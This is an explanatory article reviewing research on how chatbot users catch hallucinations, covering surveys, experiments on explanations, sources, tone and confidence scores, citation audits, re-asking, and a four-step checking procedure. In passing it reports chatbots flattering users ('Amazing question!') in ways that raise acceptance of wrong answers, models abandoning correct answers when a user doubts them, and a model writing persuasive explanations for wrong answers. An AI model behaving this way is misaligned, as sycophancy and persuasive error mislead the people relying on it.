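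However, people can only report the errors they noticed. Of those who had come across a hallucination, 58% said they recognised it mainly by the poor quality of the content. That method works for inconsistent or absurd answers, but it would miss a well-written answer with the wrong date. Trusting every answer less also doesn't help someone tell which ones are accurate, as with Ana's 30 answers.

About 11% of users told Ryser and colleagues that they adjust their trust to what is at stake. One relied heavily on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases but would never trust it on important questions outside their own knowledge. This makes sense even for people who can't recognise a false answer, because it directs their effort to the cases where an error would do the most harm. Experiments with stakes of 10 cents can't show how well people do this. But high stakes don't guarantee care.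 Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that by May 2026 had catalogued 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations, and courts have punished lawyers for citing invented authorities. Those lawyers had a professional duty to check and the means to do it. The database doesn't count the lawyers who caught such errors in time.

Experiments can also stop people from looking the answer up, which is the most obvious defence. Steyvers and colleagues told people not to look up answers to the trivia questions, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether anyone looked answers up. Outside the laboratory, people often don't check. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking it, and another by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users checked regularly.

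Such averages may hide a sharp division between users. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that people continued to rely on a chatbot during information searches even when they had fact-checking tools. Checking depended on the user, and some always checked while others never did. A warmer tone made people agree with more of the chatbot's wrong answers. People who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, perhaps because those sources corrected some errors or because careful people are more likely to consult more than one source. If the same division holds elsewhere, a checking rate of 30% could mean that three people in ten check everything and the other seven check nothing, in which case those seven would be left with nearly all the undetected errors.

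## What helps users catch errors?

General doubt about a chatbot seems to make users accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones, which doesn't help them tell the two apart. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, where the chatbot's first answer was wrong half the time, people who thought a question was hard for a chatbot were much less likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong. Printing "This answer may be wrong" under every reply might have the same effect.

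A good aid makes users accept fewer wrong answers without making them accept fewer right ones. The difference between the two acceptance rates measures how well users tell right answers from wrong ones, so a warning that lowers both rates by 10 percentage points doesn't improve their ability to do this. Such a warning can still be worth having where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one, as with drug doses.

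### Explanations

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested which explanations help people judge answers they can't check themselves. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry, and showed them DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged four right and four wrong answers and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups also saw one type of explanation: the model's full reasoning (the text it wrote while working on the problem), a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer.

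| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

People who saw arguments on both sides rejected more wrong answers than any other group, and they accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues conclude that the full reasoning and the one-sided argument persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones, so people who saw it distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw both sides. The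 one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, but it increased acceptance of right answers more.

The experiment was also small, with 25 people in each group and about 100 judgements behind each figure for wrong answers. The drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is about one standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. Asking a model for the case against its own answer is promising but needs a larger trial.

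Participants often accepted wrong answers even when they said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. In these cases, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 43.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a much larger experiment on general knowledge. They gave 308 people eight questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, along with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither.

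| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

The first two differences are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers looked more plausible than the right ones. Explanations increased acceptance of both kinds of answer. Sources alone passed both tests, raising acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

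Three of the 12 wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. For example, Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions were confined to three particular questions, so the questions themselves may explain some of this gap. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether a slip in an otherwise correct answer would make people reject it.

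### A friendly tone and a button to verify

In Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, 477 people tried what they believed was a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a prepared set, and it always replied with false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the claims more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that the conversational style weakened people's usual assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements.

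The researchers also varied whether and how people could check the reply. Some had no way to verify it, some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button that checked the claim before they could continue, and some could choose whether to click it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it.

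These results cover only wrong answers. If the button makes people suspicious of whatever they check, it might lower their trust in true claims just as much. People who chose to click may also have already been more doubtful.

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the warm chatbot began every answer with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. It roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. The estimated effect on right answers was nearly as large, although it narrowly missed statistical significance. A warm tone may therefore make people more accepting of answers in general. If so, a plainer tone would make people less likely to accept both right and wrong answers, without helping them tell the two apart.

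### Expressions of doubt and confidence scores

A useful warning has to appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Measures such as semantic entropy predict many of a model's errors, so models have some of the information this requires. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers were less confident in answers that began "I am not sure". But Palod and colleagues cite work by Xiong and colleagues in which models asked to state their confidence were often overconfident, particularly on tasks that needed specialised knowledge.

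Kim and colleagues review several experiments in which researchers highlighted the uncertain parts of an answer or added phrases expressing doubt. They report that some of these methods helped people rely on models appropriately and others did not. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment of this kind with medical questions, in which people could also search the web. Searching reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, but people who had the AI still did worse overall than people without it.

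Numerical confidence scores have a similar limit to phrases that express confidence, even though they look more precise. According to Palod and colleagues, a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores brought people's trust closer to an AI system's real accuracy but didn't make their decisions more accurate, because people couldn't tell right outputs from wrong ones when both had the same score. That study predates today's chatbots, but the same reasoning applies to them.

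Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers. It gives 50 of them a 90% chance of being right and the other 50 a 60% chance, and both figures are accurate. A reader who accepts everything gets 45 + 30 = 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. Seeing the scores may lead the reader to trust each answer by the right amount and still accept all 100, because each is more likely to be right than wrong.

Confidence scores become useful when the reader can do more than accept or reject an answer on the spot, and they help most in deciding which answers to check. A reader who rejects the 50 answers scored at 60% avoids 20 of the 25 errors but loses 30 right answers. Looking those 50 up in a reliable source instead could avoid the same errors without losing the right answers.

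### Whether cited pages support the answer

Many chatbots and search engines now attach links to their answers. A link can help only if the page supports the claim, and audits report very different figures for how often it does. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested AI search engines and research agents, including versions of GPT-5, Perplexity and Gemini, and found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%, depending on the system. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two benchmarks. On one, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On the other, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

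Two of the largest audits of 2026 examined AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 of them in March and April for *Measuring Google AI Overviews* and split them into single claims. A language model then compared each claim with the pages the overview cited. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support. For 7.0%, none of the pages mentioned the claim; for 2.7%, a page contradicted it; and for 1.4%, the pages disagreed. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers did not read cited social media posts, and pages such as weather forecasts had often changed before they were read.

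Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found much weaker support when they sent Google 3,611 health questions in September. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements, plus or minus about 12 points. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. Google's overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

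The subject matter doesn't explain the difference, because about 95% of the health claims in the audit by Xu and colleagues had support. Agnoli and colleagues used longer and more complicated questions, and support fell as the questions became more complex. The two teams also used different software to judge support. Agnoli and colleagues checked 100 of their software's judgments by hand and agreed with 81. The software was stricter than they were in 16 of the other 19, and they corrected their estimate for this.

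A cited page can also support a false statement. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by doctors, and the scores were almost unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the statements (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. This may be because the model answers largely from memory and the system then looks for pages that fit the answer.

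A right answer can come with unsupported details. The AI company Oumi ran 1,609 short factual questions through Google and found that about 91% of Google's AI overviews contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the cited pages. So a claim that a reader can't find on the linked page may well be true, but it needs another source.

### Whether readers open the links

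Citations can increase trust even if nobody reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had picked them at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When people opened one, they rejected more of the wrong answers (37.0%, against 24.2% when sources were available but they opened none) and accepted more of the right ones (81.7% against 74.8%). A good aid should do both, but opening sources may not have caused the difference, because people chose whether to click and those who did may have been more careful anyway. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is better than many of the citations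 in the audits, yet people who opened one still accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

Surveys give a rough idea of how often people click through to sources. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9% used chatbots for news, so this is a little under half of those users. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British Ipsos survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links.

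People may overstate such habits, but Yazan and colleagues recorded which pages their participants actually opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Only 1% of the ordinary pages they visited were ones the chatbot had linked to, so the people who checked were mostly doing their own searches.

Those searches did not clearly help. Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites did not predict more accurate answers, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Many web pages are misleading on the questions used, so this may be an unusually hard case. But Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people *more* likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

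### Asking again

Users can also ask the model the same question again and compare the answers. It is better to do this in a new conversation, because in the same one the earlier answer is part of the prompt and could influence the next. Asking "Are you sure?" in the same conversation is worse, since models often abandon correct answers when a user doubts them.

The value of a match depends on how the model's errors are distributed. Suppose it gives the right answer with probability p each time, and wrong answer k with probability q_k. If two independent attempts produce the same answer, the chance that it is right is

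P(right | same answer) = p² / (p² + Σ_k q_k²)

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and divides the other 40% equally among four wrong answers. If two independent answers match, the chance that they are right rises from 60% to 90%. If the model always gives the same wrong answer when it errs, a match raises the chance only to 69%. If it gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, a match lowers the chance from 30% to about 16%.

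All of these cases probably occur in practice. Google sometimes produces different overviews for the same query seconds apart, according to TechSpot, and a reader who notices the difference learns that at least one may be wrong. When Kalai and colleagues had models answer twice and abstain if the answers conflicted, the models scored better on tests that penalised errors. But when Yazan and colleagues asked chatbots which global investment firm had committed to a $5 billion India-focused fund in 2025, the chatbots named one more often than they gave the correct answer, which was that no firm had. Someone who asked five times and took the most common reply would probably have been wrong.

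Asking a different model may help more, but models learn from much of the same text and can pick up the same mistakes from it. In the same experiment, people who consulted other AI sources were more accurate when the chatbot was right, but not measurably more accurate when it was wrong. The second opinion seems mainly to have reassured people about correct answers. In an older study, *Fact-checking information generated by a large language model* (2023), fact-checks by a language model made people less likely to believe true headlines that it had labelled false, and more likely to believe false headlines that it was unsure about.

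### A procedure for checking an answer

Suppose someone is writing a printed quiz and needs to know whether Rome lies further north than New York.

1. Ask neutrally. "Which lies further north, Rome or New York?" gives the model no belief to agree with, unlike "Why is New York further north than Rome?" Kim and colleagues produced the material for their experiment by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, and it wrote an explanation for the wrong answer to every one of their 12 questions. Asking once more in a fresh conversation costs little. Different answers are a reason to stop and check, while matching ones are weak reassurance. This step rests on tests of models and on reasoning, not on a trial with readers.

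2. Isolate the specific claims. The quiz answer depends on two numbers, about 41.9 degrees north for Rome and 40.7 for New York, and anything the model adds about climate or history can be left out. This step rests on reasoning. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, the cited pages supported 89% of the claims, but 58% of the overviews still contained at least one unsupported claim, so confirming one sentence says little about the next.

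3. Open the source and find the passage that contains the claim. For the quiz, this means finding the two latitudes on the page, since a relevant title is not enough. Trials give this step some support. People who opened sources in the experiment by Kim and colleagues did better on both right and wrong answers, and people who used the verification button in the experiment by Liao and Sundar believed less of the false information. However, no trial here randomly assigned people to read a cited page.

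4. Check elsewhere what matters. A cited page may itself be wrong or out of date, so a claim that would be costly to get wrong needs a second source that doesn't depend on the first. An atlas would do for the latitudes, and the local election office for a voting deadline. This step rests on reasoning too. The trials give no support to searching the web at random, which is why it is better to go directly to whoever is responsible for the information.
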